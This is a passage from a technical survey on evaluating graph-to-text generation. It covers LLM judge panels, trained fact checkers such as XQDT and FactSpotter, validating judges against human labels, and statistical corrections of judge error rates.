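The nine judges' errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The benefit of adding judges also shrinks quickly. With the same ρ, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges can be equivalent to more than 2.6.

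*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten LLM judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. It also warns against counting each vote as a separate observation, because ten judges comparing 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but the sample is still 100 pairs. In an earlier test on Korean answers, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko et al., 2024) found that combining several large models helped only slightly and was still less accurate than using GPT-4o alone.

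A panel's results can also depend on which judges are on it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four equally. Evaluators should therefore choose the judges before seeing any scores and report each judge's results separately. The cost rises in proportion to the number of judges.

A majority vote lowers the detection rate for errors that most judges miss, such as unsupported additions. Suppose three judges each catch 10% of additions independently. A majority vote would catch only 2.8%. Flagging an output when any judge objects would catch 27%, but if each judge also wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, the panel would flag 14% of them. For corrupted names, which a good judge might catch 90% of the time, a majority vote would raise the rate to 97%, though the gain would be smaller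 if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

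## Trained checkers as an alternative to a prompted judge

A panel of LLM judges rarely catches errors that most of its members miss. A trained checker learns from labelled mismatches between data and text, so its developers can choose which errors it learns to find. Most trained checkers are small enough to run on an evaluator's own hardware. Several simpler methods lie between these checkers and the overlap metrics.

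### Comparing meanings instead of words

BERTScore and BLEURT still need references, but the output doesn't have to use the same words as the reference. For BERTScore, a language model converts each word in both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning in its sentence. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. BLEURT predicts a human rating from the two texts.

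Both metrics handle rewording better than BLEU does, but any fault in the reference affects their scores, and they don't show what is wrong with a text. A wrong word can also have an embedding close to that of the right one, which may be why BERTScore barely penalised the faulty magnesium oxide text. BLEURT's scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.73 when Huidrom and colleagues gave it the triples in place of a reference.

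Song and Gardent (2025), in *MuCAL*, removed the need for references by training a model to give a graph and its text similar embeddings. When the candidates included five corrupted copies of every graph, the model picked the right graph for 46% of 1,000 texts. Adding corrupted graphs to its training, with swapped subjects and objects or a related but wrong relation, raised this to 74%. Another version, which processed the graph and text together, was the best at matching ordinary WebNLG texts to their graphs (86%) but picked the right graph among corrupted copies only 24% of the time. A model can therefore be good at matching texts to graphs but poor at detecting errors.

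### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Dušek and Kasner (2020) applied one to graphs in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* by using a template to turn each triple into a plain sentence. For example, (Binignit, ingredient, Sweet potato) could become "Sweet potato is an ingredient of Binignit."

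To find omissions, their method checks whether the output implies each of these sentences. Any sentence the output doesn't imply identifies a missing triple. To find additions, the method checks whether all the sentences together imply the output. "Binignit is a dessert from the Philippines" would fail, because no triple implies it. This second check gives one verdict for the whole text, so it doesn't locate the addition.

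The templates are easy to write for a restaurant database with seven relations, but much harder for Wikidata. Without suitable templates, the model has to process raw triples, which don't resemble the sentences it was trained on.

### Asking questions of the graph and the text

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from the graph and answers them from the text, which reveals omissions. It also does the reverse, which reveals additions and wrong facts. In one of the paper's examples, the graph contains the facts that James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. A garbled output mentioned a "james patson" who died in California. The question "Where did james patson die?" has no answer in the graph, so it scored 0. For a correct output, the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" produced the right name and scored 1.

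Few datasets contain questions about graphs, so the researchers made their own dataset. They used a question generator trained on ordinary text to produce questions about WebNLG's human-written texts, then paired the questions with the corresponding graphs. They also scored answers with BERTScore, because a graph may have "France" where the text has "French".

Data-QuestEval's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the 2017 WebNLG human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for BERTScore and 0.51 for BLEU. When the method used the reference instead of the graph, the correlation was 0.71. The scores are easy to explain because each one comes from a list of questions and answers. But the method is slow, and it can generate questions that have little to do with the input.

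### Learning from altered graphs

Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) trained *FactSpotter*, a model that decides whether a text contains a given triple. They trained it on real matches and false ones, most of which they made by changing a triple's subject, relation or object. FactSpotter needs no templates and identifies which triple is missing. It checks only triples that are in the graph, so it cannot detect information that the text adds.

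In *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) trained an entailment model to predict precision and recall, so that it covered additions as well as omissions. They kept each WebNLG text unchanged and altered its graph, which let them calculate the correct scores. For example, "Alice is an American writer" expresses two triples, one for her occupation and one for her country. If the graph contains only the occupation, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. If it contains both plus a birth date, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3.

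The researchers machine-translated the texts into Irish, Maltese, Russian, Welsh and Xhosa. Their best version adapts the model to each language separately, which took about two hours per language on one graphics processor. They then collected human ratings of precision and recall for 50 texts in each of four languages. The table gives Spearman correlations with those ratings.

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
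|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Welsh | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Maltese | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The researchers used the model's own scores to select texts of widely varying quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach. The model's F1 scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.41 with ratings from the 2023 WebNLG task, which covered Irish, Maltese, Russian and Welsh. Those ratings were yes-or-no answers, which limits the possible correlation. The model still did better than FactSpotter, Data-QuestEval and an untuned entailment model.

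Individual scores can be badly wrong. A graph gives the metropolitan population of Ciudad Ayala as 1,777,539, and one output attributed that figure to "the country" without naming the city. People rated its precision at 0.12, but the model gave it 0.88. In another case, the human ratings were wrong. A Russian text correctly placed 11 Diagonal Street in South Africa, but people rated its precision at 0.12, while the model gave it 1.00.

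### How XQDT labels and scores a text

A developer can't tell from a precision of 0.50 which facts are wrong. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) fine-tuned language models to list the errors and then calculate the scores from the list. Each triple in the graph is correct, incorrect or omitted, and each fact that appears only in the text is extra. A triple is incorrect if the text gets one of its three parts wrong or swaps the subject and object. If two or more parts don't match, the triple counts as omitted.

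In their example, the graph has five triples about Marie Curie. According to the text, she was born in Krakow in 1867, then moved to Paris, researched radioactivity and discovered radium with her husband, Pierre Curie.

| Fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Birth place: Warsaw | Incorrect, because the text has Krakow |
| Discovered: radium | Correct |
| Birth year: 1867 | Correct |
| Field: radioactivity | Correct |
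| Death year: 1934 | Omitted |
| Moved to: Paris | Extra |
| Husband: Pierre Curie | Extra |

XQDT calculates its scores from the number of facts with each label:

$$P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{extra} + \text{incorrect}} = \frac{3}{3+2+1} = 0.50$$

$$R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{omitted} + \text{incorrect}} = \frac{3}{3+1+1} = 0.60$$

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.60}{0.50 + 0.60} = 0.55$$

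The wrong birthplace lowers both precision and recall, the missing death year lowers only recall, and the two extra facts lower only precision, but the BinEval questions that Priyanka and colleagues used would record the two extra facts as a single failure. XQDT gives no partial credit, so a text with the right person and relation but the wrong city scores no better on that triple than one that never mentions her birthplace.

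### The test on synthetic errors

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created most of their training errors by changing the graph and leaving the human-written text alone. For example, one text says that the soup ajoblanco contains almond, which belongs to the order Rosales. When they deleted the triple about the order, that part of the text became extra content. They created omissions by adding related triples to a graph, and incorrect triples by replacing one part of a triple or swapping its subject and object. They also created extra content by joining two texts and keeping only one of the graphs.

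The checkers were tested on 1,779 WebNLG pairs, of which 1,355 had errors made in the same way. GPT-5.1 was also tested, using a prompt with the same labels and a few examples. F1 measures how well a model found each type of error, on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact matching requires the reported subject, relation and object to be identical to the expected ones, while similarity matching gives credit for triples with close embeddings.

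| Error | GPT-5.1, exact | 1B checker, exact | GPT-5.1, similarity | 1B checker, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra | 18.0 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 86.4 |
| Omitted | 81.7 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 95.0 |
| Incorrect | 78.1 | 92.3 | 79.5 | 92.8 |

The checker in the table is a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It is very small by current standards, but it did better than GPT-5.1 on every type of error.

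The fine-tuned checker's lead over GPT-5.1 on extra content shrinks from 49 points with exact matching to 14 with similarity matching, so most of it comes from differences in wording. A model can copy an omitted or incorrect triple from the graph, but it has to compose a triple for an extra fact. If it reports Pierre Curie as Marie Curie's "spouse" and the expected relation is "husband", exact matching counts the report as wrong. The fine-tuned checker had learned WebNLG's relation names, while GPT-5.1 had to guess them.

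The trained checkers have the same problem outside their own dataset. A four-billion-parameter checker trained only on WebNLG scored 18.3 for extra content on restaurant descriptions with exact matching, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 18.0 on WebNLG. With similarity matching, the checker scored 80.1. Similarity matching can accept a triple that states a different fact, but it better indicates whether a model detected the extra content.

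### Whether the results carry over to real errors

The training and test errors came from the same procedure, so the checkers may have learned to recognise patterns specific to it. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues inspected 180 of the synthetic examples by hand. The intended error was present and correctly labelled in 169 of them (94%), but 26 contained other, unlabelled errors. A judge that correctly reported those would lose points. The inspection shows that the labels are mostly sound, but it can't establish whether the errors resemble those that text generators make.

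Human annotations give a better test than synthetic errors. The next table compares each model's average F1 on the synthetic errors with two results based on human judgement. The first is the correlation with human F1 ratings on the English texts that Soto Martinez and colleagues collected. The second is how well each model found naturally occurring errors in KELM, a collection of Wikidata graphs with texts generated by an older language model.

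| Model | Synthetic errors, F1 | Correlation with human ratings | KELM errors, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 59.2 | 0.79 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B checker | 87.1 | 0.78 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 4B checker | 90.4 | 0.88 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B checker | 90.9 | 0.90 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3 14B checker | 91.7 | 0.70 | 47.6 |

The objection is largely right. The 14B checker did best on the synthetic errors but worst against the human ratings, possibly because a larger model learns more of the patterns in how the errors were generated. The smallest Qwen3 checker scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.1 on synthetic errors but 23 points lower on KELM. The one-billion-parameter Gemma checker led on extra content but tracked human ratings of precision less closely than GPT-5.1 (0.74 versus 0.81).

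The 8B checker did at least as well as GPT-5.1 in both human tests, so training on synthetic errors can produce a good checker, but the evidence that it is better than GPT-5.1 is weak. With about 50 English texts, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.87. The KELM sample had 60 graph-text pairs, and the researchers labelled it themselves by reviewing the trained checkers' reports and adding missed errors, so an error that only GPT-5.1 reported could have counted as a false alarm. On the much larger set of ratings from the 2020 WebNLG task, the F1 correlation for single texts was 0.62 for GPT-5.1 and 0.63 to 0.65 for the trained XQDT checkers.

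The two kinds of rater made different mistakes on KELM. GPT-5.1 found 87% of the errors and the 8B checker found 74%, but 69% of the checker's reports were correct, compared with 64% of GPT-5.1's. Most of the trained checkers' mistakes were false alarms, often on loose paraphrases, because the texts in their training data stay close to the wording of the triples. One checker flagged "is located in" as a wrong rendering of Wikidata's relation "located in the administrative territorial entity". A checker also missed a real error, in which the text described the writer Max Frisch as nominated for a prize that, according to the graph, he received.

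It is still unclear whether trained checkers can find the unsupported additions that LLM judges miss. On KELM, the 8B checker found 88% of the extra content. On human-labelled restaurant descriptions, the XQDT checkers found at most 23% of the texts marked as having additions, but the annotators barely agreed on that label (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10). Neither dataset contains output from recent prompted systems, which produced most of the additions that the judges missed in the study by Priyanka and colleagues.

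The results for missing content are clearer on the restaurant data. Entailment with handwritten templates scored an F1 of 77.5, slightly above the XQDT checkers at about 76. FactSpotter scored 44 and Data-QuestEval 21. Training on restaurant data made little difference for the 4B and 8B checkers, but the 0.6B checker's F1 fell from 76 to 54 without it. Small checkers are therefore risky on a new subject even when they do well on WebNLG.

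### A judge built from an entailment model

Kumar and colleagues tried to make an entailment model more useful without training it on data-text errors. Their program splits the source into evidence sentences and the output into claims, then connects them in a graph whose links record support, conflict and coverage. It reports an error when it finds a particular pattern in the graph, such as a claim without support, and identifies the evidence involved. This entailment graph is separate from the knowledge graph that the text describes.

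On 390 answers written from retrieved passages, news articles or structured data, the program found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge that also saw the source. It raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the LLM judge. It did better than the LLM judge on texts written from structured data and worse on question answering. The same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it compared claims and evidence in simple pairs, so the gain came from how the program combined the model's results.

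The program failed on summaries that paraphrase their source. It flagged 96% of the faulty summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance. On a wider collection of claims it reached 0.621, while MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, has a published score of 0.750.

Graph-to-text generation lies somewhere between these cases. Names and dates often appear in the text unchanged, but "nationality: USA" may become "is American". Kumar and colleagues didn't test knowledge graphs, so their result for structured data is encouraging but not conclusive for graph-to-text generation. In their evaluation, a small language model decided whether each reported error matched a marked one, and no person checked its decisions.

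### Choosing between them

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Good references exist and the aim is a quick overall comparison | BLEURT or BERTScore, alongside an overlap metric |
| The data use a few fixed relations | Entailment with a template for each relation |
| The texts are in Russian or Welsh | The regressor of Soto Martinez and colleagues |
| The graphs resemble WebNLG, the texts are in English, and the evaluation will run often | An XQDT checker with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
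| The subject is new, the wording is free, or the rules may change | A prompted LLM judge |

A trained checker such as XQDT has fixed weights and labels every triple in the same format. These are better reasons to choose it over an LLM judge than cost, which rarely matters to the choice on graphs as small as WebNLG's. An LLM judge is easier to adapt. An evaluator who decides to accept "plays for" as a paraphrase of "club" can add a line to the prompt, while a trained checker would need new training examples.

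The entailment-graph judge is worth trying when texts repeat their data almost word for word and people need to see the evidence for each reported error. Neither a trained checker nor an LLM judge detects additions reliably enough to be used alone, so it is safer to run both and have a person read every text that either flags.

A checker can also help train a generator. Song and Gardent used checkers to rank candidate texts, and used the best and worst as training examples. Evaluators should then score the system with a different tool, because training may have raised the generator's scores from the checker without making its texts more accurate.

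## Checking a judge against human labels and reporting its scores

A judge or checker that worked on one dataset may fail on a new system or a new kind of graph, so evaluators need human labels for some of the outputs they are scoring. Many researchers skip this step. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to extract evaluation methods from papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 3,334 papers on text generation, 433 used both LLM judges and human evaluation, but only 254 of those compared the two. Of the other 179, 76% could have done so because they had people and judges rate at least one criterion in common. These counts are approximate, since people who checked 90 papers agreed with the LLM 89% of the time on whether a paper made the comparison.

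### Drawing and labelling a sample

The human-labelled sample should cover every system and every graph size, because systems make more errors on larger graphs. DeepSeek marked 8% of T5-large's outputs as unfaithful for graphs with one or two triples, and 26% for graphs with four or more. A small random sample may miss the largest graphs, since only 4% of the WebNLG 2020 test graphs have seven triples. Wang and colleagues therefore spread their 50 human-rated outputs evenly across graph sizes.

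Sampling graph sizes evenly distorts the overall error rate. Graphs with four or more triples make up 57% of such a sample but only 40% of the test set. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies the error rate for each size by that size's share of the test set and adds the results.

The number of faulty outputs in the sample limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge's recall. In the 110-graph study by Priyanka and colleagues, DeepSeek caught 11 of T5-large's 14 faulty outputs, a recall of 79% (95% confidence interval 52% to 92%). Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take roughly 60 faulty outputs, which means labeling about 600 outputs if one in ten is faulty.

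At least two people should label each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the systems' names, and a third can settle disagreements. The judge's flags can help find errors that these people overlooked, but only after the blind labels are final. Reviewing only the flagged outputs favours the judge, because the review can turn false alarms into correct detections but can't reveal errors that both the judge and the people missed. The reviewer should therefore recheck some unflagged outputs too, and report the agreement before and after the review.

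People and the judge also need to answer the same question. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. The judges saw one or two summaries at a time and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One paper gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another made up its own. Under these conditions, a judge may disagree with people because it was asked a different question.

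The next step is to measure how well the human raters agree with one another on each type of error, since no judge can match raters who disagree. Priyanka and colleagues can't provide this figure because only one author labelled every output. Wang and colleagues had two raters, but their table reports agreement between each rater and each judge, not between the two raters. So neither study can show whether a judge disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another.

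### Raw agreement and kappa when errors are rare

The last step is to compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels, separately for each system and error type. The table shows this comparison for DeepSeek's faithfulness verdicts on the 110 graphs.

| | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs that the judge flagged | 11 | 1 |
| Faulty outputs that it missed | 3 | 8 |
| Correct outputs that it flagged | 10 | 5 |
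| Correct outputs that it passed | 86 | 96 |
| Raw agreement | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The judge agreed with people on 97 of the 110 outputs for each system. Kappa compares this raw agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For T5-large, the judge flagged 21 of the 110 outputs and people flagged 14. If their judgments were independent, both would flag (21/110)(14/110) of the outputs and both would pass (89/110)(96/110), for a chance agreement of 73.0%. They actually agreed on 88.2%, so kappa is (0.882 − 0.730)/(1 − 0.730), or 0.56. For Nemotron, agreement was also 88.2%, but this is barely above the 87.3% expected by chance. The 95% confidence intervals for kappa are roughly 0.35 to 0.77 for T5-large and −0.17 to 0.32 for Nemotron.

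Wang and colleagues argue that raw agreement is more informative than kappa when nearly all outputs are good, because kappa then falls towards zero even if the raters almost always agree. They are right that rare errors lower kappa. On T5-large, DeepSeek caught 79% of faulty outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. A judge with these rates would have a kappa of 0.56 if 13% of outputs were faulty, but only 0.20 if 2% were.

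This effect explains little of the difference between the two systems, though. People faulted 8% of Nemotron's outputs, and at that rate a judge with the same skill would still have a kappa of about 0.48. The rest of the fall to 0.07 occurs because the judge missed eight of the nine faulty outputs. Raw agreement hides this failure, since a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.8% on Nemotron, higher than DeepSeek.

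Wang and colleagues' figures have the same problem. On unsupported content, their two raters agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on 90% to 94% of the 50 outputs. The first rater rejected one output and Claude rejected three, and they disagreed on four, so Claude must have approved the output that the rater rejected. The same arithmetic for the other three pairings of a rater with a judge shows that neither judge rejected any output that either rater rejected for unsupported content, though the judges agreed with each other on 98% of outputs. For omissions, GPT-5.5 approved everything, so its 92% agreement with the first rater is just the share of outputs that this rater approved. Each rater rejected only one or two outputs for unsupported content, which is too few to prove that the judges are poor at finding it, but the high agreement isn't evidence that they are good at it.

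A measure that doesn't depend on how common errors are avoids the dispute. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J for choosing a judge. J is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags minus the share of correct outputs that it flags:

$$J = R - F$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags at random or never flags has a J of 0. DeepSeek's J is 0.79 − 0.10, or 0.68, on T5-large and 0.11 − 0.05, or 0.06, on Nemotron. J removes the effect of rare errors, but the gap between the two scores remains. J does not reflect sample size, so a report should always include the four counts with it.

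### Correcting a judge's error rate

With R and F from the labelled sample, an evaluator can estimate the true error rate, p, from the share of outputs that the judge flags, q. Solving the earlier formula, q = Rp + F(1 − p), for p gives:

$$p = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Epidemiologists call R the sensitivity and 1 − F the specificity.

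DeepSeek flagged 17.5% of T5-large's 1,862 outputs on the full test set. With R = 11/14 and F = 10/96, the corrected rate is (0.175 − 0.104)/(0.786 − 0.104), or about 10%. The rate falls because the judge raised more false alarms than it missed errors. The other judge, GLM, flagged 12.1%, or 11.9% after correction. The correction narrows the gap between the judges from more than 5 points to 1.5. This closer agreement is encouraging, although both corrections rely on the same human labels.

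DeepSeek flagged 8.5% of Nemotron's outputs. With R = 1/9 and F = 5/101, the corrected rate is 58%, although people found faults in only 8% of the sample. The formula divides by J, which is about 0.06 here, so it magnifies every small error about 16 times. If the judge had caught two of the nine faulty outputs instead of one, the corrected rate would have been 21%. GLM caught none, so its J is negative and the formula returns an error rate of −77%. The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), and neither judge clearly does so on Nemotron.

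Any corrected rate needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in q, F and R. Lee and colleagues use this variance, here written for error rates:

$$\text{Var}(p) \approx \frac{1}{(R-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{R(1-R)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here n is the number of outputs judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and faulty outputs in the labelled sample. With the adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval is 0% to 20% for T5-large, which includes the uncorrected 17.5%, and 0% to 75% for Nemotron, which rules out very little. For T5-large, more than 90% of the variance comes from the 110 labels, so running the judge on more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

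A bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many resamples of the data, gives a confidence interval without a variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one after GPT-5.4 had classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew a new set of reviewed papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity, then applied the correction. It drew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are not independent. The equivalent for graph-to-text generation is to draw whole graphs, each with every system's output.

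These intervals do not account for bias in how the researchers chose the sample. Priyanka and colleagues selected their 110 graphs to include every size from one to seven triples, with at least five graphs of sizes six and seven, rather than drawing them at random. If the judge's recall or false alarms change with graph size, R and F from this sample will be wrong for the full test set. The 10% for T5-large is therefore better as an illustration of the method than as a measurement.

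### Why each system needs its own labels

Labels are expensive, but one set seems to be enough to correct the scores of several systems. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of faulty outputs differs between the labelled sample and the test set, as long as R and F stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when R and F differ between systems.

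They clearly differ here, because the two systems make different kinds of errors and DeepSeek misses most of Nemotron's errors. The next table shows how each choice of labels changes the corrected rates.

| Source of R and F | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's own labels | 10% | 58% |
| T5-large's labels for both | 10% | −3% |
| All 220 labels pooled | 22% | 2% |
| *Faulty according to people, in the sample* | *13%* | *8%* |

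The pooled version is the most likely to mislead, because both numbers look plausible. It makes T5-large appear 11 times as likely as Nemotron to produce a faulty output, although people found 14 faulty outputs from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron.

Fiedler found a case in which correcting a judge's scores with shared labels made a wrong result worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so Gemma wrongly appeared to be clearly worse. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With separate labels, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

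Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values with its interval, before using shared labels. For T5-large and Nemotron the difference is 0.62, with an interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.93, which rules out sharing labels. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the interval included zero, the shared correction still produced a 9-point gap between two models that were 0.3 points apart.

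### When human labels are enough

Someone with 110 labelled outputs can also ignore the judge and report the rate from the human labels alone. That rate is 12.7% for T5-large, with an interval of 8% to 20%, and 8.2% for Nemotron, with an interval of 4% to 15%. Both intervals are narrower than the corrected ones and require the same labelling work.

Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on faulty and correct outputs, it must be right about 93% of the time when 10% of outputs are faulty, and about 96% of the time when 5% are. The required accuracy therefore rises as the systems under test improve. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini was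 accurate enough for an easier one.

Fiedler generally had better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$p = p_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}}), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{q(1-q)}$$

The bracket is the difference between the judge's flag rate on all outputs and on the labelled sample. If the judge flags a larger share of the full set, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the estimate rises. The weight λ shrinks towards zero as J does, so a useless judge barely changes the human figure. The estimate is about 12% for T5-large and 8.5% for Nemotron. The Nemotron estimate matches DeepSeek's raw flag rate only by coincidence. If the sample were random, DeepSeek's verdicts on all 1,862 outputs would add as much precision as about 50 extra human labels for T5-large, and less than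 one for Nemotron.

PPI++ needs human labels for every system and a sample that represents the test set. Without a representative sample, Lee and colleagues' correction is safer if R and F are stable and J is high. Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

### Whether agreement with people shows that a judge is valid

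Checking a judge against human labels assumes that the labels are correct. Chehbouni and colleagues question this assumption, using the social sciences' distinction between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers usually defend LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, but this supports the judges only if the ratings are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite reviews that found vague instructions and undefined criteria in two decades of human evaluation. They also cite evidence that correlations can be artificially high when people are unsure of their own ratings.

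Reliable ratings can still be the wrong standard, as with the crowdworkers whose ratings of summaries were almost unrelated to a judge's. Narayanan measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on which system had written the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article instead, so they couldn't be used to rank the systems. This doesn't prove that the experts were right, and they had seen one another's scores before their final round. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says who the raters were and what they did.

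Agreement also depends on the criterion. Yang and colleagues had people read 70 of the papers that compared judges with human ratings. The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Agreement on overall quality therefore doesn't show that a judge agrees with people on fluency.

These criticisms are weaker for questions about single facts. Two people who read the graph carefully will nearly always agree on whether a text gives Ray Griggs's birth year, and their answer measures coverage directly. The criticisms are stronger for labels of unsupported additions, because a rater who doesn't check every phrase against the graph will accept plausible details. Evaluators can test for this by including a few texts with known additions in the labelling task.

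### Synthetic errors in place of labels

Texts with known errors can also replace human labels. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026), an LLM rewrites reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination. A good metric should give lower scores to more damaged texts. Eigler and colleagues ranked metrics by how well they did this, then compared the ranking with one based on human ratings.

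The two rankings correlated at above 0.9 in some tests on Czech and Slovak question answering. For English-to-Czech translation the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.49, and for summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which LLM was used to damage the texts and how it was prompted. The study tested metrics such as BLEU, chrF and BLEURT, but not LLM judges or text generated from graphs, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for them.

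The correction requires the judge's recall on the errors that a system really makes and its false alarms on that system's correct outputs, and even a perfect ranking would not provide these. XQDT, the trained checker described earlier, illustrates the risk of relying on synthetic errors, since its largest version did best on them but worst against human ratings.

Synthetic errors are still useful for rejecting a judge. An evaluator who has the graph can add a fact, swap a name or drop a triple and know exactly what is wrong. A judge that misses most of 100 planted additions will probably miss real ones too. A hundred cases also measure recall to within about 10 points, while the 110-graph study had only 12 additions. The LLM that plants the errors should be different from the one under test, and a person should confirm that each edit produced the intended error and no others. A judge that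 passes still needs a test on real outputs.

### What a report should state

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge scores covers the exact quantity, the correction method, the design of the labelled sample, confidence intervals and the judge's accuracy on each system. The table shows such a list completed for DeepSeek's verdicts on T5-large, with details of the human labelling added.

| Item | DeepSeek on T5-large, WebNLG 2017 |
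|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of outputs that fail at least one of three faithfulness questions |
| Judge | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning off, plus the full prompt |
| Labelled sample | 110 of 1,862 graphs, covering all sizes, not random |
| Raters | One author, then a second who reviewed disputed cases and saw the judges' explanations |
| Agreement among people | Unknown |
| Judge against people | 11 faults caught, 3 missed, 10 false alarms, 86 correct passes; J = 0.68 |
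| Recall by error type | All 10 contradictions and corrupted names, few or no additions |
| Raw error rate | 17.5% |
| Corrected error rate | 10%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 20% |
| What the interval covers | Chance in the choice of outputs and labels, but not the non-random sample or repeated runs of the judge |

The report needs a separate column for every system. When J is close to zero, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for an estimator that gives a better answer. For Nemotron, the report should leave out the corrected rate and state that people found faults in 9 of 110 outputs, that the judge flagged one of those 9, and that the judge's 8.5% flag rate does not estimate how often the system is wrong.
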